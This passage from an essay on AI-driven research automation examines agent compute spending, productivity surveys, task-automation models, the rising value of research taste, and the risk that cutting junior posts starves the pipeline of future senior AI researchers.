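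Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. University researchers were also more sceptical of explosive progress than those at the leading companies.

OpenAI already uses a lot of compute to make its researchers more productive. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of compute a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is well above the base salary OpenAI offers new research scientists with doctorates, although running its own models costs the company less than the list price. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

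In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months with the best agents. If six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, agents raise each person's productivity by at least 67% or so. In the standard production formula, with a weight of one-third on researchers and an elasticity of 1, that makes research only about 19% faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic is much larger, perhaps because agents also save compute by helping to choose better experiments, or because METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, where AI helps most. The survey question was also hypothetical.

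### Does automation make experienced researchers more valuable?

If AI can do only some tasks, the people who can do the others become more valuable. Tadepalli has a model of AI research in which every task contributes to the result and none can fully replace another. If AI did its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity, total research would depend only on how quickly people did the rest. They could concentrate on those tasks, so with an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, the value he uses, the ceiling rises steeply:

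| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible research output, with the same people |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Half | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 35 |
| 90% | 370 |

At the ceiling, where AI labour is unlimited, doubling the number of people who can do the remaining tasks doubles output. When AI can do half the tasks, each of these people therefore adds six times as much as before. Real gains would be far smaller, because no company has unlimited AI labour and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Still, the model explains how AI can make researchers who can do the remaining tasks more valuable while eliminating the value of those who can't.

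Employers in AI safety also told MATS in late-2025 interviews that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. Senior engineers notice and correct bad design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and someone later has to rewrite the tangled result. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the daily experiments. When asked about this later, the report's author said that AI companies still want Iterators but now look for ones with "extreme research taste".

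On this view, the slow and expensive part of training is worth more than before. A student who spends five years learning which questions matter would graduate with the skill that AI agents lack. Programming quickly would be less of an advantage, because AI now does it for a few dollars.

However, research taste may not stay scarce for five years. A trained language model has beaten experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better. The Rundown AI reported that interviewees at OpenAI said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

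In one forecast, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, even without any further speedup from automation. In the version of their main model that fits METR's estimate, AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. They inferred this from the pace of progress rather than testing it, and it fits poorly with agents that couldn't tell when their own experiments had failed. Taste is probably several abilities, though, and agents may already be decent at suggesting ideas and predicting results but still poor at deciding what would settle a question.

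In the timing model, automation therefore raises both q and p. If AI makes good judgement so valuable that q for a degree rises from 1.5 to 3, the highest p at which the degree breaks even rises from 8% to 20%. The degree is then still worthwhile if the same progress raises p from 5% to 15%, but not if it raises p to 30%. People who already have good judgement gain from the higher q without having to wait, so automation is much better for a senior researcher than for a student deciding whether to spend years becoming one.

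### Where will senior researchers come from?

People usually become senior by doing junior work for several years. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, so they might stop training the future senior staff they say they will need most.

The damage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, loses 10% of them each year, and replaces them with ten juniors who each have five years' experience. If employers halve the number of junior posts today, there will still be 100 seniors in five years, because juniors already in training will fill the vacancies. Five years after that there will be about 80, and the number will keep falling towards 50. An employer who then wants more seniors will have to wait five years to train them.

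Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others. A company that trains junior researchers may lose them to a competitor just as they become useful. If every company reasons this way, nobody will train the experienced researchers they all want to hire. Cutting junior posts makes sense if AI replaces senior researchers before the shortage arrives, which would happen on the AI Futures Project's dates but almost certainly not on the expert panel's.

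Day-to-day learning is changing even for juniors who have jobs. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some teams at OpenAI stopped holding office hours, when colleagues could bring them problems, because agents now do much of the troubleshooting. A newcomer probably gets a working fix faster from an agent. But someone who took a broken experiment to an expert could also watch how the expert found the fault, and the expert might say that the experiment wasn't worth fixing.

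Public evidence from 2026 doesn't show junior posts disappearing. OpenAI still recruits recent graduates and runs a residency, and the Anthropic and MATS fellowships have grown. These schemes mostly take exceptional beginners, and several are temporary, so they could grow while ordinary entry-level jobs shrink. The expectation that demand will fall is also based on impressions from interviews rather than vacancy counts. An annual count of people starting their first permanent research job, split between safety and capabilities, would show much more clearly whether entry-level jobs are shrinking.

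If companies cut junior posts, doctorates could become more important as a way to learn. A company hires a junior mainly for the work, which an agent may soon do more cheaply, whereas a university admits students partly to train them. But professors also rely on students to run experiments, and some may prefer agents because they cost less.

Agents could also shorten the training itself. If they cut a six-month experiment to one month, a student could complete 60 experiments in five years instead of 10. By the earlier comparison, those 60 results would supply more than twice as much information as weekly verdicts from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. A student could then learn in a year or two what used to take five, but only by predicting each result in advance and studying the failures. A student who let the agent choose the experiment, run it and explain the outcome might finish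 all 60 without learning to judge experiments.
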